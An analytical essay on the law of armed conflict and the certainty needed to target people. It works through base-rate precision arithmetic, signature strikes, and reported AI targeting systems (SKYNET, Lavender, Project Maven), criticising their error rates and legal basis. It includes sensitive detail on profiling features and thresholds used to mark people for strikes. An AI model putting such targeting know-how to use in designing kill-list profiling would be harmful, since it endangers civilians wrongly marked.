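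This gap is wider when software supplies the names. An officer who trusts a decision-support system may honestly believe that everyone on its list is a fighter. That belief would pass a test of sincerity, but whether it passed a test of reasonableness would depend on whether anyone should have trusted that system, in that city, with those error rates. The revised text mentions both good faith and reasonableness, and Michael Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, reads it as a standard of reasonableness. His reading is better, because under a test of sincerity commanders could use their ignorance of a system's failings as a defence.

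Other critics thought the Department had gone too far. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, whose argument William Boothby summarises in Articles of War, pointed out that the Protocol's rules apply only once doubt has arisen, whereas the American text seems to require soldiers to treat everything around them as civilian. That may be awkward for a tank crew facing an armoured division, but it is a sound starting point for software that searches a city, where nearly everyone is a civilian.

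Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, criticises the Department for treating measures against cognitive bias, such as training and having a separate team challenge an identification, as policy that goes beyond the law. He argues that if a force knows a bias leads to misidentification and knows how to reduce it, reducing it is a feasible precaution and therefore a legal duty. The same reasoning applies to any known tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily. Boothby also provisionally extends the duty of good faith to the people who procure, test, develop and install automated systems, as well as those who command them.

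### Whether the law sets a number

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for how sure an attacker must be. Norway's standard implies one of just over 50%, but most armed forces describe the required certainty in words. Some of the best-known phrases come from policy rather than law. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss say both policies can demand more than the law does.

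In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) argues that artificial intelligence will push armed forces to quantify how certain they are about a target. Software can estimate the probability that a target is legitimate, and its users must then decide what probability amounts to an absence of doubt. Vestner offers 80% as an example. The threshold could vary with the target and the situation but could never fall below 50%, because the system would then be more uncertain than certain.

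If a threshold were published, lawyers could examine it in advance, and investigators could later check whether a unit had followed it. But an 80% threshold would allow a force to attack 1,000 people who each had an 80% chance of being a lawful target, and the force should expect to kill about 200 people who were not. A commander might reasonably act at 80% in a single urgent case, but a person who approves a system for a thousand such attacks should have to justify those 200 expected deaths.

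Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold for another reason. In their view, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. They express this as an inequality, in which an attack is acceptable if

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, multiplied by the chance that the strike kills or destroys it and the chance that the loss then has the hoped-for effect on the enemy. The probability of harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike kills the person misidentified.

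In a simple case, a bomb is about equally likely to kill a man whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so that factor cancels out, and killing the right man is certain to have the desired effect. The odds of a correct identification must then exceed the value of the harm divided by the value of the effect. If the two values are equal, the attacker needs a probability above 50%. That threshold rises to 80% for a minor fighter whose death would be worth a quarter as much as the harm, and falls to 20% for a senior commander whose death would be worth four times as much.

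Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the inequality mechanically, because nobody can put exact values on its terms. Even as a way of thinking, it is troubling because it sets no minimum level of certainty apart from the ban on speculation, so a valuable enough target could justify a strike on someone who is probably a civilian. They base their model on proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but proportionality concerns people near a lawful target, while here the possible civilian is the person being targeted.

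The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, sets a minimum level of certainty. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and there must be enough evidence to justify forming any belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's importance falls, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. But Haque's approach fits the ban on attacking civilians better than theirs, because it never lets military advantage make up for evidence that falls below the minimum.

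In an earlier proposal, Corn borrows tiers of certainty from American search-and-seizure law. An attacker would need reasonable suspicion to target soldiers and military equipment in a conventional battle, probable cause for objects that normally have civilian uses, a preponderance of the information for a civilian taking part in hostilities, and something like clear and convincing proof for an unconventional target outside the area of active hostilities. The tiers are defined in words rather than as probabilities, but they rightly vary how much information an attacker needs with the setting.

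Other lawyers object to scores altogether. Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misguided, because how certain an attacker must be depends on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake. Boothby thinks courtroom ideas of evidence and proof don't belong in targeting. The ICRC holds that only people should make legal judgements, and that the signs that an object has a military use are too "nuanced" for a generalised profile.

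The objection is right about what a score can mean. A score of 0.8 may measure only how closely a man's behaviour resembles that of people previously labelled as fighters. It is a probability of lawful status only if those labels applied the right legal test and the people where the system is used resemble those where the labels were made. The score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Three phone records and three years of surveillance could both produce 0.8, though Haque's second requirement would distinguish between them. The software still needs a cut-off, which can sensibly serve as the minimum score an output must reach before anyone considers it, with the legal judgement still to come.

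### Why the place of use matters

The minimum should apply to the system's precision in the place where it will operate. Precision is the share of the people marked who are lawful targets. Suppose a decision-support system scans a city of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters who may lawfully be attacked. It detects 90% of the fighters, so it marks 900 of them. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also marks 9,990 of the 999,000 civilians. Only 8.3% of the people it marks are fighters.

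The maker could truthfully call this system 99% accurate, because it classifies 989,910 of the million people correctly. Yet about eleven of every twelve people it marks as fighters are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 999 to 1, so even with a small error rate among civilians and a high detection rate among fighters, the system marks far more civilians than fighters.

To reach 90% precision while still finding 900 fighters, a system could mark no more than 100 civilians. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before. Even Vestner's 80% would require a rate of about 0.02%, and 50% would require 0.09%. Testers would need a very large sample to demonstrate rates this low, and the rate could still be much higher for one group of civilians even if the average were good.

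Suppose a weapon that looks for tanks has the same two error rates. In a column of 100 vehicles, 60 of them tanks, it marks an average of 54 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles, a precision of about 99%. If the column disperses and the weapon searches a motorway with 6 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, precision falls to about 5%.

| Place | Lawful targets | Others present | False-positive rate | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Precision |
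|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1,000 fighters | 999,000 civilians | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| City, better system | 1,000 fighters | 999,000 civilians | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Armoured column | 60 tanks | 40 civilian vehicles | 1% | 54 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Motorway | 6 tanks | 9,994 civilian vehicles | 1% | 5.4 | 100 | 5% |

Whether an attribute is adequate depends on the place and time. A force that has approved a profile for one front needs to recalculate the figures before using that profile on another.

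The calculation for the city assumes that someone knows how many fighters live there, which is seldom true. Precision would be about 15% with 2,000 fighters and about 4% with 500. A system may report the same confidence in both cases, because nothing in its output shows how many fighters there are.

Requiring a second attribute can greatly improve precision. If the second attribute had the same error rates as the first and were fully independent of it, the system would mark 810 fighters and about 100 civilians, for a precision of 89%. But real attributes are seldom independent. A shopkeeper whose customers include fighters will phone them, meet them and appear near their houses, so a mistake on the first attribute makes a mistake on the second more likely. This is a good reason to prefer independent types of intelligence, as Denmark does.

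The list with 8.3% precision could still help analysts decide where to look next, because fighters are about 80 times as common on it as in the city at large. But it would not justify an attack under any of the national standards described above. Each person on it has an 11-in-12 chance of being a civilian, which leaves substantial doubt, and no commander who knew the figure could honestly believe otherwise.

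## Signature strikes and profiles learned from data

In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the targets are and fires because their behaviour or circumstances fit a pattern, or signature, associated with fighters. In a personality strike, the attacker targets a particular individual, as when the United States killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. Byrne (2018), in *A Dangerous Custom*, considers signature strikes more prone to error because they rest on circumstances and observed conduct instead of intelligence about one person. American forces were carrying out signature strikes years before software could generate the signatures. People wrote the early signatures and decided to fire. Decision-support systems now make the same kind of inference from far more data.

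### American practice in Pakistan and Yemen

The looser rules began in Pakistan in early 2008, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), which draws on a *New York Times* report. Until then, American operators had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. Afterwards they could strike a convoy that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Barack Obama reportedly objected when the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see men associated with terrorist activity but did not always know who they were. But he let the practice continue, and in April 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to use it in Yemen.

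Almost everything the public knows about the signatures comes from anonymous officials. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* reports that the Obama administration had never spoken publicly about signature strikes, though officials gave reporters vague examples. Those for Pakistan included training camps, bomb-making, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, large groups of armed men, and "consorting with known militants". Byrne's statement that the administration acknowledged the strikes is less accurate and relies on newspaper accounts. Two former officials did speak by name. Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, mentioned armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was a male between 20 and 40.

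The reported rules for Yemen were stricter. Officials said they needed signs of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans before striking, and that they did not target foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government. Experts told ProPublica that some strikes still appeared to hit local militants.

Signature strikes probably made up most American drone attacks. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, the main legal study of the practice, says they were the vast majority. In the abstract he posted on Opinio Juris as *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, he cites a Reuters report that only 8% of some 500 militants killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier or mid-to-high-level figures. That figure measures rank, though, and an attacker may also know the identity of a low-ranking militant. An American official gave more direct evidence in 2011, saying that signature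 strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had.

### Heller's sorting of the signatures

Heller asks whether each signature, if observed correctly, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person was doing what the signature describes. The UCLA International Institute (2013) reported on a lecture in which he applied these tests to some of the roughly 14 signatures that officials had described.

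| Signature | Heller's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate | Moving weapons for fighters can be participation in hostilities, but merely being armed is not, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate | The compound is a military objective, though one that civilians mainly use is a target only while it has a military use |
| Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | Inadequate | Age, sex and location do not establish any part in the fighting |
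| "Consorting" with known militants | Inadequate | Civilians also meet militants |
| Travelling armed in a truck through an area al-Qaeda controls | Inadequate | Men there may carry guns and share trucks without belonging to al-Qaeda |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on its meaning | Guiding an armed group or bringing it ammunition during hostilities is enough, but recruiting, financing, feeding or housing fighters is not |

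Heller's article sorts the remaining signatures in the same way. He accepts al-Qaeda training camps, planning attacks and handling explosives. He rejects a camp that merely looks suspicious in territory al-Qaeda controls, because it could belong to anyone. Four others depend on the facts: armed men travelling towards the fighting, running a training camp, training to join al-Qaeda, and resting places. The armed men may be going to fight or going home. People at rest are lawful targets if they belong to the armed group, but not if they are civilians who once helped it.

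According to the UCLA report, the three rejected signatures in the table "blatantly violate the evidentiary requirement". The more basic fault seems to be that these attributes don't make someone a lawful target even when they are proven. An attacker could prove beyond doubt that a man was 25 and standing in a district where al-Qaeda operates and still have no legal ground for killing him, so more surveillance of the same attributes wouldn't help.

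Some of the signatures Heller accepts are also too broad as officials worded them. "Transporting weapons", for example, covers driving ammunition to a port as well as to a firing position, though only the second is direct participation in hostilities. Finding that a compound is a military objective does not make everyone inside a lawful target, and the attacker must still count civilians there, such as a cook's children, when judging proportionality.

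Even when a signature is legally adequate, the evidence that someone fits it may be missing. Heller pointed out that confirming membership of an armed group can take long tracking, intercepted communications and human sources. Intelligence agencies were unlikely to spend that effort on the low- and middle-level militants whom signature strikes mostly killed, and they had few intercepts or informants in the parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the strikes took place. Dense towns and thick vegetation also made it hard to tell individuals apart from the air. Attributes that would satisfy the law, such as a role in planning attacks, are harder to observe from a drone than legally insufficient ones, such as carrying guns in a truck.

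### Military-age men in a strike zone

American forces have used the term "military-age male" both to choose targets and to count the dead, but it has no fixed meaning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* notes that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan, the similar term "fighting-age males" covered anyone aged 15 to 70, who could be subject to a biometric scan. Munter's range for drone strikes was ages 20 to 40.

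The phrase "military-age male", or "MAM", goes back at least to Vietnam. A reader commenting on Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* quotes Colin Powell's memoir, in which helicopter crews who spotted a possible MAM in black pajamas fired in front of him. If he moved, they took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him, so a farmer running from the first shots would have been treated as hostile.

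Being a man of military age is some evidence that a person is a fighter, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents, of whom 2,500 are men of military age, and all 100 of its fighters are among those men. A resident picked at random has a 1% chance of being a fighter, and a man of military age has a 4% chance, so 96 of every 100 men of military age are civilians. Under the revised American manual, age and sex alone are not enough. A separate objection is that sex is a protected trait.

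The label can also affect how people interpret everything else they see. In 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada tracked three vehicles on a mountain road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, several miles from a special forces unit that was about to search a village. Geographical Imaginations describes the episode using the US military's redacted investigation, so this attack is better documented than any strike in Pakistan. The crew called the vehicles a "convoy", took cylindrical objects for rifles, described adolescents as military-aged males, and treated praying as a sign of the Taliban. After about three hours, two helicopters attacked and killed at least 23 civilians, including women and children.

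None of the crew's observations was strong evidence, but each made the next more convincing. Once the crew had labelled the passengers "military-aged males", they could more easily take a long object in a passenger's hands for a rifle. A scoring system can make the same mistake by adding up related attributes as if they were independent.

In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported, citing several unnamed officials, that when the Obama administration counted casualties, it in effect treated "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good".

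The government later denied the rule in that form. In a May 2013 summary of its policy on such strikes, the White House said that it did not deem all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. The Director of National Intelligence repeated this in a July 2016 report, which Byrne discusses, and estimated that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The denial could be true even if the government followed a weaker version of the rule and counted such men as combatants whenever it lacked evidence either way.

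Some readers of Heller's post on Opinio Juris urged caution, because the newspaper had only unnamed officials' understanding of a document that nobody outside the government had seen. Another pointed out that counting the dead after a strike differs from applying the legal test before one. That is correct, and nobody has shown that the counting rule was also used to authorize strikes. Heller replied that secrecy should not protect a government from criticism, and that people could accept its officials' statements as true until it disavowed them.

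A counting rule can still influence later targeting if its counts are used as data. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 60 of them fighters, and no later intelligence clears the other 40. Under the reported rule, the records show 100 combatants. Anyone who tested a signature against those records would find no errors. Software trained on them would learn to treat whatever the 40 civilians had in common, perhaps using the same road or market, as a sign of a fighter.

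### Whether an unnamed person can be a lawful target

Defenders of signature strikes can fairly reply that the law does not require an attacker to know a target's name. Soldiers rarely know whom they are shooting at, and an artillery crew may fire on an enemy trench without knowing the name of anyone in it. Heller agrees that some signature strikes clearly comply with the duty of distinction.

Even when attackers have a target's name, they may kill the wrong man. On 2 September 2010, NATO's force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy shadow governor in Takhar province. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, an election agent for a parliamentary candidate, and that nine other campaign workers had died with him. Special forces had followed a telephone and the social network around it. "We were not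 tracking the names," one source told her, "we were targeting the telephones." NATO's force maintained that it had killed the man it intended to kill, but Clark's investigation, as Geographical Imaginations recounts it, gives good reason to doubt this.

The fault therefore lies in particular signatures and the evidence behind them. But this reply is a stronger defense of the method in principle than of actual American practice. Nearly everyone in a trench is a soldier, which was not true of a village in Pakistan's tribal areas. The attacker also often relied on a pattern because it lacked the sources that would have identified the person, and those same sources would have revealed a mistake.

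The reply also assumes that the law of armed conflict applies. The United States took that position for all its signature strikes, and Heller disputed it. Where there is no armed conflict, human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and Heller concludes that this would rule out most signature strikes that the law of armed conflict permits. A state's right to defend itself against armed attack may justify violating another state's territory, but in his view it does not settle whether killing the individual was lawful.

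### What changes when software learns the signature

A learned signature is built from examples instead of a rule. Developers collect records of people whom someone has labelled as fighters and of other people, and an algorithm searches for combinations of attributes that separate the two groups. It then scores everyone else on how closely they resemble the labelled fighters.

Lawyers can examine a written criterion such as "consorting with known militants" and reject it, as Heller did, but they can't easily do the same with a weighted combination of 80 attributes, most of them innocent on their own. A model may give consorting a large weight even if nobody listed it as a criterion. The people who choose the training examples also make a legal decision, often without noticing, because a model trained on "people linked to the group" will find more such people, whether or not they fight.

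Models also search on a larger scale. Analysts in 2010 could watch only a few roads at a time, and they usually had a reason to look at a particular one. A model can score every phone in a country overnight, so its results will include many more harmless people whose habits resemble a fighter's.

Analysts were already moving in this direction before they had models learned from data. The journalist Gareth Porter, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, criticised the link analysis behind the military's kill-or-capture list in Afghanistan because it counted calls and visits without distinguishing between kinds of relationship. A doctor or a landlord could therefore look the same as a deputy commander who made as many calls. A phone number with several links to numbers on the list was likely to be added to it.

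### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) project that used machine learning to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. In May 2015, The Intercept published slides about it from documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The slides document the method and its claimed results, but not a strike that followed from a score.

The system used phone metadata, which covers when and where phones connected and to which other phones, but not what anyone said. Its roughly 80 features described how people travelled and used their phones. Behaviour treated as suspicious included taking only incoming calls, often changing SIM cards or handsets, repeatedly switching the phone off, making overnight trips, and travelling with particular other phones. The algorithm was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different parts of the data and combines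 their votes into one score.

The NSA had very few couriers to learn from. According to Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Ars Technica, 2016), the developers used seven known couriers and about 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They trained the system on six of the couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh. When the system was allowed to miss half the couriers, the slides gave a false-positive rate of 0.18%, or 0.008% for the best version.

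Even at those low rates, a system applied to a large population would wrongly mark many people. Grothoff and Porup put the number of people whose metadata SKYNET analysed at 55 million. At a false positive rate of 0.18%, it would wrongly mark about 99,000 of them, and at 0.008%, about 4,400. If 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, the best version would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the people it marked would be couriers. If only 100 were couriers, the share would be about 1%.

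The rates were also uncertain. Finding four out of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate between about 18% and 90%. If the developers measured the 0.008% rate on the 100,000 random phones, it is based on eight phones.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment would be wildly optimistic if it had tested the model on records used to train it. Leaving one courier out of the training data at a time partly avoids this, but the seven couriers came from a known cluster and may have had contacts and routes in common. Everyone else was sampled at random, which leaves out most of their social ties because it rarely picks both a man and his brother. The test may therefore have shown that SKYNET could pick out members of one connected group from people who mostly had no ties to each other. That is much easier than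 finding an unknown courier in a whole city, where everyone has social ties.

One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A journalist who covers militancy travels to the same towns as a courier and contacts some of the same people, so the score may have reflected his phone use quite accurately. But the metadata could not show that he was travelling there to interview people.

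Zaidan later sued the American government, saying he believed that his identification by SKYNET had put him on a "Kill List". His fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, interviewed local militants as part of his reporting on rebels in Syria, and said he had been at the scene of four aerial attacks in June 2016. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the judge dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not plausibly shown that a SKYNET identification led to a place on such a list.

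That gap also weakens the Ars Technica headline. Martin Robbins argued in the *Guardian* in 2016 that there was no evidence that the algorithm had killed anyone, let alone thousands, and that the slides described a way of finding people to investigate. He seems to be right about the evidence. A list on which one person in ten is a courier could help analysts trace the couriers' leaders, but strikes based on it would be indefensible. Nine in ten people on it would not be couriers, and being a courier is not itself a legal ground for attack. A courier who carries a commander's orders for an ambush may be directly participating in hostilities, but one who carries family letters is not.

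### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system. According to six anonymous intelligence officers, it scored nearly everyone in Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported their account in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (April 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine with the Hebrew site Local Call. All six had served during the war that began in October 2023 and had been involved in using AI to choose targets.

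They said that Lavender gave people a score from 1 to 100, after learning the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham took examples of suitable features from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. People in Gaza had ordinary reasons to do all of these things, especially during the war, when bombing and evacuation orders forced most of them to move. A feature that might have been informative in peacetime would have lost much of its value within weeks.

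Early in the war, the sources said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The number varied as officers changed the threshold. About two weeks in, the army reportedly approved wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% were correct. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

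If 10% of the 37,000 people on a list were misidentified, 3,700 people would be on it by mistake. In a population of 2.3 million, the same errors would give a false-positive rate of only about 0.16%, so a military spokesperson and a critic could describe identical results in very different terms. The 10% figure is the relevant one for the people on the list because it is the share of them listed by mistake.

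The actual error rate may have been higher, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. One source said that the developers had used "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Sources also said that the system wrongly marked police, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the checkers accepted any link to Hamas, a policeman or a clerk could have counted as a correct identification. The ICRC's test requires a continuous combat function, and even the broader American test requires that the person be functionally part of the armed group.

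Checking for a man's voice would have caught very few of these mistakes. The sources explained that Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female target meant an error. But a wrongly marked policeman, cousin or namesake would usually be male too, and the check can't establish whether a man belongs to an armed group because it only detects when a woman has the phone.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It describes the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It says analysts must examine each target independently to establish that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives.

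The two sides agree that a tool brings together intelligence on suspected militants and that people authorise attacks. They disagree about whether it predicts membership and how carefully people check. One piece of evidence on prediction does not depend on anonymous sources. In April 2024 the *Guardian* reported on a video from a 2023 conference in which an Israeli intelligence official, a colonel called Yoav, described his unit's method. The unit started from known members of a group, calculated features from their circles, ranked other people and set a threshold. He said that the unit had used this method in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the blanket denial if that denial covers everything Israeli intelligence has done, but it doesn't confirm how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

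Later reporting has added examples without settling the dispute. In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted an Israeli intelligence officer, again anonymous, who had found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's files. It listed about 1,000 students taking an exam. He said it was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that the system could have wrongly flagged the students if he had not caught the mistake. He caught it by looking at the document, which would be difficult to do in 20 seconds.

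In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database of named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that the figures were incorrect. Even if they were accurate, they would not measure Lavender's precision, because the death toll includes people who died beside a target or in strikes unrelated to the system, and the database leaves out fighters Israel had not named.

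In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) lists Lavender among systems that reportedly identify and rank targets by opaque metrics. He argues that these systems let a state present civilian deaths as computing errors and spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable for the decision. This concern applies whether the error rate was 10% or 30%. But whether a particular strike was lawful depends on the evidence in the targeted person's file and what the officer did with it, and for most of the 37,000 people, nobody outside the Israeli military can examine either.

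### American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven, an American object-detection programme, is one of the few AI decision-support systems for which strikes before and after its introduction can be compared. Its software can recognise a vehicle, but that does not establish whether the vehicle belongs to an armed group.

In 2019, American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, known as Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of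 a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. If Manson's account and Barakat's are both true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people misidentified the men in it.

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with the civilian-harm monitor Airwars on 18 November 2026, compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years up to December 2017 with those in the two years after. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, takes the date from Manson, who reported that Maven reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase that month. The ratios below come from the counts summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

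| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

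The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. The reported fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes before and 32 of 153 after. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the true rate had not changed. Shabibi's more modest conclusion is that he finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and there is no sign in these figures that strikes became safer for civilians.

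They do not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous either, because American policy changed in the same year. In March 2017, Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that Somalia had previously come under Obama's "near certainty" standard, and that the new directive made "a huge difference". According to The Nation, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States before the change, but afterwards Africa Command could attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, with less vetting by other agencies. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors.

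These changes would be enough to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths even without software. They also widened the legal category of people American forces were looking for, from members who threatened the United States to members in general, so even a perfectly accurate system would have had more people to find.

The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Dividing the data into three periods (before March 2017, March to December 2017, and after December 2017) would show whether the increase began with the policy or with the software, though nine months of strikes would be a small sample. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not would be better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

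It is still plausible that Maven contributed by speeding up the work, since its aims included finding more targets and striking them faster, and the number of strikes did rise. Its early accuracy is also a concern. According to Manson, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had thousands of hours of drone footage to train on. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told The Intercept and Airwars that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

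After the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said on the record that Maven had helped identify targets, Airwars reports. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the military admitted later that year that the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. The military did not say in that admission whether Maven had flagged the place where they died, what it had detected there, or what an analyst had added before the strike.

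Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The article reports at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November.

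## Race, sex, religion and other protected traits

A rule that treats every man of military age in a district as a fighter uses sex and age to decide whom to kill. It breaches the duty of distinction, since neither trait makes anyone a lawful target. It may also breach the ban on adverse distinction, which covers traits such as race, religion and sex. Lawyers disagree about whether that ban governs attacks or only the treatment of people a party to the conflict already holds.

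### The ban and its grounds

The ban has been part of the law since the first convention on wounded soldiers in 1864, according to *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature of the Civilian Population* (Timmermans, 2022), a master's paper on how war affects different groups of civilians. The ban's best-known version is Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It sets minimum rules for non-international conflicts and binds armed groups as well as governments. The ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) gives its text, and the ICRC's *Non-discrimination and armed conflict* describes the parallel rule for the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, which has a different list of grounds.

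| Provision | People covered | Grounds named |
|---|---|---|
| Common Article 3 | People taking no active part in hostilities, including captured and wounded fighters | Race, colour, religion or faith, sex, birth, wealth |
| Article 12, First and Second Conventions | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of the armed forces | Sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions |
| Article 13, Fourth Convention | The whole population of the countries in conflict | Race, nationality, religion, political opinion |
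| Article 75, Additional Protocol I | People in the power of a party to the conflict | Those in Common Article 3, plus language, belief, political or other opinion, national or social origin, and any other status |
| Customary Rule 88 | Disputed | The same as Article 75 |

All of these lists are open-ended. Article 13 introduces its grounds with "in particular", and the others end with "any other similar criteria" or nearly the same words. Age and disability are not on any of the lists, but they can qualify as similar criteria.

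The prohibition covers only "adverse" distinctions. According to the ICRC, medical staff may treat the most urgent cases first, and differences arising from legal status, such as that between civilians and combatants, are not adverse. An army that attacks enemy soldiers and spares civilians is therefore not discriminating in this sense.

### Whether the ban covers attacks

The ICRC explains that the law of armed conflict traditionally has two branches, one protecting people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners and the inhabitants of occupied territory, and the other regulating fighting. Nobody disputes that the ban belongs to the first.

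The layout of the treaties supports confining the ban on adverse distinction to people in a party's power. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I covers only such people, and the Protocol does not repeat the ban in its rules on attacks. Rule 88 comes from the customary-law study's chapter on "fundamental guarantees". The Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Additional Prosecution Authorities for the Prosecution Final Trial Brief* (2006) reproduces that chapter, whose introduction limits the guarantees to people hors de combat and to civilians in a party's power who take no direct part in hostilities. There is also a practical argument for this limit, since a prison commander can easily find out whether Muslim and Christian prisoners get the same rations, but a pilot seldom knows the religion of anyone on the ground.

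The case for a wider ban starts with Rule 88, which forbids adverse distinction "in the application of international humanitarian law". On its face, that includes the rules on attack. The study found no indication that some rules allow adverse distinction, and no state that had claimed such an exception. The best treaty support is Article 13 of the Fourth Convention. It opens a part of the Convention that protects the whole population, not just people whom a party holds, and forbids attacks on civilian hospitals. Even on a cautious reading, a force that bombed the hospitals of one religious community and spared the rest would seem to breach Article 13.

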